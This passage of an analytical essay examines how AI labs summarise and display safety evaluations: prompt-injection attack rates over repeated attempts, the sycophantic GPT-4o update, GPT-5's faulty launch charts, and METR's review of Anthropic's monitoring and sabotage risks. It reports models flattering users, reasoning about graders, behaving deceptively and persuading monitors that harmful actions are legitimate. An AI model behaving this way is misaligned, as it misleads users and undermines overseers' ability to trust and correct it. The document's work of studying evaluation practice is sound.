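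OpenAI changed one of its displays for a similar reason. Its card for Astra included results on how often the model reasoned about how it would be graded. Six days after publishing the card, the company removed a plot comparing metrics "to reduce confusion", though the change log doesn't record who was confused. It also added examples of the model's reasoning and distinguished more clearly between thinking about the grader and acting on those thoughts to undermine the test.

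### From the full results to the summary

Companies also have to decide which results go in the summary. Google DeepMind puts its full evaluation results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide "essential information", including known limitations and safety performance. Anthropic and OpenAI begin their system cards with an overview of a few pages.

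A summary can omit an exception that appears in the full results. Anthropic writes in its executive summary that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. In the detailed results, Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, while Opus 5 refused 93.75%. The share of tasks that Mythos 5.1 did not refuse was therefore more than twice that of Opus 5. Anthropic notes the difference beside the table but not in the summary.

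"Comparable" is still defensible, because Mythos 5.1 matched Mythos 5 and slightly beat Sonnet 5. The gap with Opus 5 is also only borderline statistically significant, assuming the two sets of results are independent. But someone who read only the summary would have no reason to ask about the gap.

The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Putting the benefit and the drawback in one sentence makes it hard for a reader to notice only one of them. The summary also describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error.

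Anthropic also tried using an AI to check for omissions. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a draft of the alignment section of the Fable 5.1 card and access to many internal discussions, and asked whether the draft was fair. Mythos 5 found it accurate, with reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". For example, the draft didn't mention a borderline test result on sensitive content. Anthropic replied that it had left the result out because it was within the noise. An outside reader can't judge that decision without the number, and a model made by the same company is not an independent auditor. But publishing the objection does let readers know about the omission.

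Internal policy experts also read the transcripts behind the scores and noticed behavior that a reviewer could hardly have worked out from the percentages. Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what a user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. It was also slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic exercise.

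### Attack success and the number of attempts

Real attempts at an attack are not independent. If they were, an attack that works 1% of the time would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on an earlier Gray Swan test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the 4.7% rate would have risen to about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

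A likely reason is that some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed against half of the targets and none succeed against the other half. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each target the attacker has broken only about 43% of them, because half can't be broken. A single-attempt rate therefore isn't enough to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker, so the tester has to measure that risk.

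Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes such measurements. On the benchmark built from competition attacks, the chance of a successful attack on Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. For Opus 5, it was 0.4% after one attempt and 4.8% after 15. For tests with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts on each scenario, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The table shows some of these results for models allowed to reason before acting.

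| Test | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, newer attacker, extra safeguard | Fable 5.1 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
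| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |

The extra safeguard, which checks material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but it stopped every attempt in only two more scenarios. The result should therefore impress a reviewer who expects attackers to get one try, but not one who expects them to try 200 times.

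In the computer-use test, which model looks better depends on the measure. Fable 5.1 allowed fewer successful attacks than Opus 5, two against five. But Fable's two were in different scenarios, while Opus's five were all in the same one, so Opus looks better when counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeded. Anthropic considers the difference in successful attempts indistinguishable from noise. The coding results differ far too much to dismiss as noise, and the order of the two models there depends on which attacker the tester used. This is partly because Opus 4.8 answered many of the requests.

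Percentages can also hide how few scenarios a test contains. VentureBeat reports that an attacker broke through Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use test 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use test. If the earlier test also had 14, breaking one more scenario would have raised either figure by about seven points.

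OpenAI reports its results against hidden instructions as a "defender success rate", which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That rise of 3.56 points sounds modest compared with the same change expressed as attack success, which fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of the earlier rate. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have gone from a 98% chance of at least one success to a 19% chance. For jailbreaks over several turns, OpenAI also plots success against the number of attacks, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

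The measure shown on a live scoreboard could affect how red-teamers work. If it counted successful attempts, the easiest way to raise the number would be to repeat an attack that already works. Counting broken scenarios instead would reward moving on to a new scenario. This is a guess about incentives, but a company could test it by giving two teams the same targets and different scoreboards.

### Stopping when the dashboard shows a winner

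Some of the most relevant evidence on how people use dashboards comes from A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and measures which does better. Companies test chatbot updates in much the same way. The software typically refreshes the result as data arrive, and the person watching can end the test at any time.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015) reproduces a typical commercial dashboard on which the displayed confidence rises above a 95% threshold during a test, producing a false positive. Standard p-values and confidence intervals assume that the experimenter decided in advance how much data to collect. Someone who keeps checking the results is more likely to see random variation cross the threshold.

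Suppose a candidate model is exactly as good as the current one, and a team plans 1,000 comparisons. If the team checks the results only at the end, it has a 5% chance of finding a significant difference in either direction. If it checks after every 100 comparisons and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%. About half of those false alarms would favor the candidate, so a team that stops only when the candidate is significantly ahead would wrongly announce a better model about 10% of the time instead of 2.5%.

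Berman and colleagues reported in 2018 that experimenters stopped tests when the displayed confidence crossed a threshold, though later work disputes how common this is. Stopping at a 95% threshold would be unusually good evidence that the threshold matters, because the data just below it are almost the same as the data just above it. It wouldn't prove that the display was responsible, since an experimenter who had always planned to stop at 95% would do the same with a plain list of numbers. To test the display's effect, a company would have to hide the threshold line from some experimenters and show it to others.

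The people watching these tests sell products online, and most can run another test next week, but a release reviewer who acts on a false positive may put a worse model in front of millions of users. However, reviewers usually see results after all the prompts have been run, so the problem applies mainly to trials with real users and to teams that keep adding prompts until the win rate looks convincing.

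*Always Valid Inference* argues that users are right to want to act on data as it arrives, and that the statistics should change to allow it. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built such statistics into a commercial product. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each moment of the test, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. People can therefore watch the test continuously and stop whenever they like without raising the rate of false alarms.

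A confidence sequence corrects for repeated looks at the results, but each interval is wider than an ordinary one calculated from the same data, so a real improvement may take longer to confirm. It also doesn't correct for other problems, such as unrepresentative prompts. If the first 300 comparisons all came from coding prompts, a team that stopped there could have a valid interval for coding and still know very little about how the model handles a user in distress.

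## Two release episodes and an outside review

A large, statistically sound trial with real users can still mislead the people deciding on a release if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday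 it began restoring the previous version.

Engineers made many candidates for the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in trials preferred the replies of one candidate, called HH inside the company, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check" and thought it felt off.

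The two accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI wrote a week after the release that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. In that case, the people deciding on the launch may have been told only that something was "slightly off", even though their colleagues had already identified the problem.

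### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had no sycophancy score. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, but OpenAI was still developing its own test. Without a score, choosing the most popular candidate model could easily favor flattery. If OpenAI tried five candidates, and half of the variation in their popularity came from real quality and half from flattery, the winner would on average be about 0.8 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate, even if nobody wanted a flattering model.

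The user trial was also a poor check on the training. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it looked at the same kind of rating, among other results, in such trials. A model that had learned to earn approval therefore did well in the trial. A larger trial would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing the problem.

But the missing test can't explain everything, because OpenAI was willing to accept some sycophancy in exchange for other improvements, even after the public complaints. It went back to a March version called GG, which was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in math, science and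 coding.

Another explanation is that reviewers trusted numbers more than impressions. OpenAI says it considered whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and chose to launch because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision and wrote that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its metrics.

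This is good evidence that the trial results outweighed the testers' warning, but not that they did so because they were numbers. They also came from many more people, and from the customers the product was meant to please. To isolate the effect of the format, an experimenter could keep the warning the same and present it to some reviewers as "felt slightly off" and to others as "four of six testers would delay the launch". (The second version would need to be true, and would add some information about how widely testers shared the concern, so even this comparison wouldn't be perfectly clean.)

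The launch rules probably also mattered. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to block launches. If it had treated sycophancy the same way, a bad score could have appeared on the dashboard without stopping the release.

Commercial pressure is another factor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the Times investigation, reports that management approved the release to prioritize engagement metrics. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are a little more cautious, writing that performance metrics won out over vibes. The metrics they mention include users' preferences as well as how often users returned.

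Commercial pressure can influence a release by affecting what the company measures, even if no one overrules a safety concern. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, which was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. The people reviewing HH therefore had a return rate to consider but no measure of whether the model flattered users. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the return rate as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful.

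These explanations are compatible, and none requires a badly designed chart. Neither OpenAI nor the Times describes the screen or document in which reviewers read the results. The testers' warning may have had its own heading or a line at the bottom, or it may have come up only in conversation. The episode is strong evidence that people can give favorable metrics more weight than a correct warning, but it can't show that a different layout would have changed the decision.

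### What changed afterward

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and to block launches over problems with deception or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

The evidence on how this has worked is indirect. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at MIT also found improvements. But better training could have produced these results even if reviewers paid no more attention to testers than before.

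The commercial pressure continued. In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A better test of the new process would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because testers objected to a model with excellent metrics, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report one.

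### The GPT-5 launch charts

OpenAI's launch video for GPT-5 in August 2025 contains a much clearer example of a faulty display, though its audience was the public. About five minutes in, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on a coding benchmark. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both.

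In OpenAI's GPT-5 launch chart, the bar for o3, an earlier OpenAI model that scored 69.1%, was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, so its bar should have been about 8% taller than o3's. If the bars for GPT-5 and GPT-4o were in the right proportion, GPT-5's bar was about 2.4 times as tall as o3's. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes the chart as giving an impression of "total dominance" at a glance, when GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3.

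A second chart, shown about 25 minutes later, compared how often the models behaved deceptively in coding tasks. It labeled GPT-5's rate as 50.0% and o3's as 47.4%, but GPT-5's bar was shorter. Here the label seems to have been wrong, since OpenAI's written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%, which would make its bar about a third as tall as o3's.

Viewers should have trusted the labels on the coding chart and the bars on the deception chart, but they couldn't have known that from the screen. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* reports that the graphs made the model look better at avoiding deception than it was. That conclusion is natural if you trust the printed 50.0%. But according to the figure in the written announcement, GPT-5 was deceptive about a third as often as o3, and the label made it look slightly more deceptive.

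A careful reader can recover the right numbers from a chart with a truncated axis. When a chart's labels contradict its bars, the error is easy to notice, but the reader needs another source to correct it. Altman soon called the error a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI apologized for the "unintentional chart crime".

These charts are weak evidence that OpenAI's release reviewers saw similar ones, since companies make launch slides to present a model they have already decided to release. The written announcement gave a different figure for deception, which suggests that the mistake was made while preparing the presentation, not in the evaluation. Software that draws bars directly from a table of results is also unlikely to make this kind of error. An internal dashboard is more likely to have an axis that starts at an odd value or a missing margin of error.

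Whoever reviewed the slides internally either didn't compare the bars with the labels or didn't check them against the written announcement. People who already know that a new model is better may not look closely at a chart that seems to confirm it. This is a guess, because nobody has published an account of who checked the slides or what they knew.

### What METR saw in the private report

An accurate, well-drawn display can also leave out the evidence that would change a reader's mind. Such omissions are hard to document because outsiders usually can't see what is missing. An exception came in October 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, reviewed part of a safety report from Anthropic.

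As the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three possible sources of catastrophe: misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic argued that the risk from misalignment was low, partly because its models were unlikely to be able to do much in secret and partly because safeguards, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would probably limit the harm.

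The public version of the report has redactions, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the internal version. METR's reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the process.

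The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR agreed the risk was low as of July 15, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR didn't credit the safeguards or the alignment training, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

The internal version included examples of worrying model behavior and of how the monitoring systems had responded. After reading them, METR concluded that the monitoring was weaker than the public information suggested. It also raised its estimate of the risk from two ways a model might sabotage safety research. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

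METR also criticized what the report did include. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert abilities to judge whether a model could evade its monitors. METR thought this was a poor substitute for testing the monitors directly, because the benchmark missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and models had since used similar tactics in real incidents. METR recommended having people attack the whole monitoring system to look for gaps. A reader of the public report could have raised this objection without seeing the withheld examples, so not all of the disagreement came from omission.

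### Omission and framing

Unlike framing, omission removes information. Readers can't work out from a general description of a monitoring system how it responded to a particular incident. METR's reviewers were right to change their view after reading the examples, because the examples were new evidence. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the public version lowers the score that even an ideal reader could achieve.

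A careful reader can learn something from an omission if the report marks it. Suppose a reader thinks weak and strong monitoring are equally likely, and that a company would redact its examples 80% of the time if the monitoring were weak and 40% of the time if it were strong. After seeing the redaction, the reader should put the chance of weak monitoring at 67%. If the report left the examples out without marking the gap, the reader would have no reason to update. But even a marked gap is ambiguous evidence, because companies also redact material that could help attackers or competitors.

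Missing information doesn't always change the conclusion. The biosecurity organization SecureBio reviewed the sections on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, and agreed with the company's assessment. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. METR also read an unredacted report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

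Sometimes a company combines omission with a choice of wording. The public version of the August report describes AI's speed-up of Anthropic's own research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that an overall speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

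The public wording compared the estimate with two but didn't say how close it was, so a reader couldn't tell whether Anthropic's figure was 1.2 or 1.97. Anthropic had some basis for its wording, since it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the difference between those figures matters for a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

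METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that its reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Its main analysis of benchmark scores put the recent rate of progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The headline "about twice as fast" also relies on evidence that the public can't examine.

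Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. If an outside reviewer has private access, fewer people have to trust the company, but everyone else then has to trust the reviewer. In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff roughly the access of its own risk team and gave up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic still makes the final decision on whether information falls into a category it can remove. METR can disclose how much access it had, and 春夏冬 observes that this may be the only way for outsiders to learn that something important is missing.

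### How strong the causal evidence is

The three cases involve different readers, and only the GPT-4o update and METR's review concern people who were evaluating a model or its risks.

| Case | Who read the display | Fault | Evidence that the fault changed a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI's release reviewers | No sycophancy score; layout unknown | Good evidence that metrics outweighed testers; none about layout |
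| GPT-5 charts | The public and journalists | Bars contradicted their labels | Journalists described false impressions; no link to the release decision |
| METR's review | Outside reviewers of a risk report | Public version omitted examples | Reviewers report that the examples changed their assessment |

METR's review has the most direct evidence of an effect, because the reviewers identified the material that changed their judgment. But they had already read the private report, and it's hard to estimate what you would have thought without it. METR could test this by asking one team to record its risk estimates after reading only the public version, and again after reading the private one. A second team that read only the private version would show whether writing down a first estimate had anchored the first team's later one.

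These cases also came to light in unusual ways. Users complained loudly about GPT-4o, millions of people could check the GPT-5 charts, and Anthropic let outsiders read an unredacted report. If a misleading dashboard led a company to delay a good model, or to release one only slightly worse than its predecessor, the public would not complain and the company would probably not write a post-mortem. The published record therefore can't show how often displays mislead release reviewers, or whether they more often make reviewers too confident or too cautious.

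## Experiments on displays meant to reduce bias

A company can try a better dashboard without first measuring how often its current one has misled reviewers. Researchers have tested several designs that might help. Some change how a chart shows uncertainty, while others change what people read or decide before they see a result. The participants were mostly online workers and students making decisions about buses, seawater samples and moles, so a good result is a reason to try a design with release reviewers but only weak evidence that it will work for them.

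### Quantile dot plots

A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot. Readers can estimate a probability by counting dots instead of comparing areas under a smooth curve.

In the invented safety test, the interval for the change in harm includes zero, which a reviewer could easily take to mean "no difference". That mistake would be hard to make with a 50-dot plot of the same data. For a reviewer who began with no opinion, about 44 dots would be on the side where the candidate is more harmful and six on the side where it is safer.

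*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested dot plots and other displays on 408 workers from Mechanical Turk. Participants decided up to 40 times when to go to a bus stop. They lost coins for waiting there, and after each decision they learned whether they had caught the bus. By the last decision, people with 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw a single predicted arrival time (95% interval 2 to 8). The dot-plot group's choices were also more consistent.

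The benefit is modest, since people without information about uncertainty already earned about 92% of the best payoff. It also came with practice, as people learned from each bus they caught or missed. A release reviewer may make only a few decisions a year and wait months to see how a model behaves in public, so they would learn much more slowly this way.

Other participants read a sentence giving a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. People who saw the 60% or 99% version eventually did nearly as well as those with dot plots, but people who saw the 85% version barely improved. It isn't obvious why the middle value did worst, but the result suggests that whether a written interval helps may depend on which probability the designer chooses.

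Adding more dots doesn't necessarily help. Fernandes and colleagues summarize earlier work by Kay and others in which plots with many dots on a small screen did no better than a smooth curve, perhaps because people stopped counting.

### Animated outcomes

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result. Viewers see how much results vary instead of working it out from an error bar.

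Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed 288 online workers the amounts of two chemicals, A and B, in vials of seawater. Participants saw either animated hypothetical outcome plots, error bars covering 95% of the vials, or violin plots, which are wider where values are more common. They estimated how often B would be larger than A. If A and B were the scores of an incumbent model and a candidate model, this would be the candidate's win rate.

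| Correct answer | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plot | Average error, error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 11 points | 37 points | 38 points |
| 76% | 13 points | 35 points | 42 points |
| 96% | 9 points | 45 points | 54 points |
| 85%, with A and B closely correlated | 10 points | 63 points | 60 points |

Participants who saw static charts were less accurate than if they had answered 50% every time. Their answers were off by an average of 45 points with violin plots and about 49 with error bars, whereas always answering 50% would have been off by 29. Some participants probably misunderstood the question, and the animation may have helped mainly by clarifying it.

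The static charts in the last row also left out information, because separate bars can't show that A and B rise and fall together. A dashboard has the same problem when it draws separate bars for two models that answered the same prompts.

Animation made averages harder to read. When the values varied a lot, viewers of the animation misjudged the average by 9.6 units, compared with 4.2 for violin plots and 2.1 for error bars. The animation didn't take significantly longer to use.

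*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments in which online workers decided which of two underlying trends had probably produced a set of noisy data. The task was adapted from a New York Times article about jobs reports. Participants could choose correctly from weaker evidence with hypothetical outcome plots, which are animated, than with error bars or static charts that drew many possible lines at once. A reviewer has a similar task when deciding whether a harmful-response rate is actually rising from month to month.

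In 2020, Kale and colleagues tested designs that included dot plots and animations, and found that better perception may not lead to better decisions.

Animation would add little to a win rate, because the dashboard already shows how often the candidate beats the incumbent. It could help more with average quality scores, where readers tend to underestimate how much individual answers vary. Animating single replies would be a mistake for rare harms, because many viewers would never see one. Participants in the seawater experiment typically watched 89 frames, and at a harmful rate of 0.8%, about half of people watching that many replies would see no harmful ones. Each frame would have to show the result of repeating the whole test, such as "13 harmful replies in 2,000".

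### Confidence as a frequency

Displays usually show an AI's confidence in an answer as a percentage. Some psychologists recommend frequencies instead, such as "72 out of 100", because people often reason better about counts than about probabilities.

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared ways of showing an AI's confidence to 50 people, mostly young and well educated, who judged whether moles in 15 photographs were cancerous. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. One group saw no confidence figure, a second saw the model's raw confidence, and a third saw a percentage that the researchers had corrected to match how often the model was right. A fourth group saw the corrected figure as counts, for example that in 100 similar samples the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

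Only people who saw counts were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was more confident (p < 0.001). But when they had started with the right answer and the AI gave the wrong one, they still switched 57% of the time, compared with 44% for people who saw no confidence figure. The formats didn't differ significantly on this measure, though each group had only 18 to 24 such cases, so the experiment could have missed a large difference.

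The wording of the counts may also have influenced the result. If a well-calibrated model assigns 72% confidence to each of 100 moles being benign, it should classify all 100 as benign and be right about 72 times. The figure of 51 instead comes from multiplying 72% by 72%. This calculation makes the final count fall from 81 to 36 when confidence falls from 90% to 60%, which exaggerates the difference between confident and unconfident answers. That exaggeration may have made people pay more attention to the AI's confidence, so a plain "72 out of 100" would be a better test of the frequency format.

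### Ranges during a week of use

Most of these experiments took less than half an hour, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, followed 51 rideshare and food-delivery gig drivers for up to seven days as they used a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings. Some drivers saw only average estimates. Others also saw pessimistic and optimistic estimates, based on the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings.

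Before drivers had tried the recommendations, average trust was higher with ranges (4.18 out of 5) than without them (3.34, p = 0.028). The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making errors more visible. After the week of use, average trust was 3.52 with ranges and 3.59 without them, and the difference was not significant.

Another group saw ranges with more cautious wording that described what a driver earns on average instead of what "you will earn". These drivers trusted the tool less from day to day than those who saw ranges with the ordinary wording, but they relied on it more than those who saw only averages. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers counted anyone who skipped the next day's survey as no longer relying on the tool, and only 33 of the 51 drivers finished the week. The study also did not test whether any version helped drivers choose better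 working hours.

Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they focused to some extent on the optimistic estimate. A reviewer who is keen to launch an AI model could similarly remember only the end of a safety interval that makes the model look safer.

The tool didn't show drivers how far off its past estimates had been, although two of the four people interviewed earlier had asked for this. The study therefore didn't test whether a record of past errors helps. Drivers did trust the tool more on days when their earnings met or exceeded its estimate, which suggests they would use such a record. A release dashboard could provide one by showing the rate of harmful behavior that tests predicted for each of the last few models next to the rate the company later measured in public use.

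### Judging before seeing the score

People who commit to an answer before they see an AI's advice can't anchor their first judgment on it. Cao and colleagues report that in earlier work, including a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, delaying the AI's suggestion or slowing people down significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is only a partial remedy. All participants in the mole experiment did this, yet when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 46 of 86 cases. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have done worse that way.

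Judging first also doesn't protect people when they and the AI make the same mistake. The AI misjudged one mole that 88% of participants also got wrong. When the AI agreed with people's first answer, they changed it in only 6 of 375 cases, and when they kept it, their confidence rose by an average of 14 points out of 100.

A release reviewer could read a sample of transcripts and write a provisional recommendation before opening the totals. A random sample of 50 replies from the invented candidate would contain no harmful ones about two thirds of the time, which might give the reviewer an overly favorable first impression. Adding all 26 harmful replies from the two models would solve that problem but could make both look far more dangerous than they are, so the display should label those replies as specially selected.

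The first judgment can also become an anchor. Someone who writes "release" after reading 50 pleasant replies may be reluctant to change that judgment when they see the safety totals.

### Hiding the model's name

Blinding means hiding which model produced a result. No published experiment seems to have tested whether it changes release reviewers' recommendations, but an experiment by Chu and colleagues offers indirect support for trying it. Students gave ratings closer to a system's own ratings when its description made it sound more advanced. A reviewer might similarly read the same reply more generously if it came from "our newest model".

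A real model's name, unlike the description of that fictional system, can be necessary for interpreting its results. For example, one of OpenAI's sets of jailbreak prompts puts the company's older models at a disadvantage, and a reviewer who doesn't know which model is older can't account for this. A reasonable compromise would be to label the models A and B while the reviewer reads transcripts, then reveal their names with the totals.

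### Showing both frames

A display could also print "0.8% harmful" and "99.2% safe" together. If one phrase worries readers and the other reassures them, the effects might partly cancel out, or readers might remember whichever phrase supports what they already think. Nobody seems to have compared showing both phrases with showing each one alone.

The closest evidence comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which tested error and accuracy framings separately. In the first experiment, 175 students sorted images of fictional tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample, which made up a sixth of the images. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third saw no figure.

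On the samples where the AI was wrong, the three groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing errors protects people better than emphasizing accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a difference of 7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 19, so the experiment is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

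Students who had read "80% correct" estimated that 35% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, while those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%. The group given no figure came closest to the true rate, with an estimate of 22%, yet made the most errors by following bad advice, which suggests that people can estimate a system's error rate well and still miss individual errors.

Vicente and Matute also describe Kim and Song's earlier work differently than Hunsicker and colleagues do. In Vicente and Matute's account, Kim and Song found that showing people either "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate" reduced their acceptance of the AI's advice, with no difference between the two wordings. So the evidence that positive wording makes people accept more advice is weaker than Hunsicker and colleagues' summary suggests.

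### Warnings about AI error

Vicente and Matute then tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Participants from Prolific sorted the same kind of images with a biased AI's help, then sorted more without it. The table shows how often they made errors on the type of sample where the AI's advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
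|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 198 people | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second, 198 people | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third, 243 people | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third, 243 people | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third, 243 people | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning had a significant effect in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. Averaged over both experiments, people made errors on about 24% of these samples with the warning and 32% without it. In the third experiment, people who had the AI and the warning still did far worse than people who never had the AI.

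The task was also too easy to show the main drawback of warnings, which is that they may lead people to reject good advice. Participants rarely made mistakes on the samples where the AI was right. On harder tasks this problem can be substantial, as it was for people who learned that an AI was overconfident. Warnings also failed to stop over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, and warnings about truncated axes have had mixed results.

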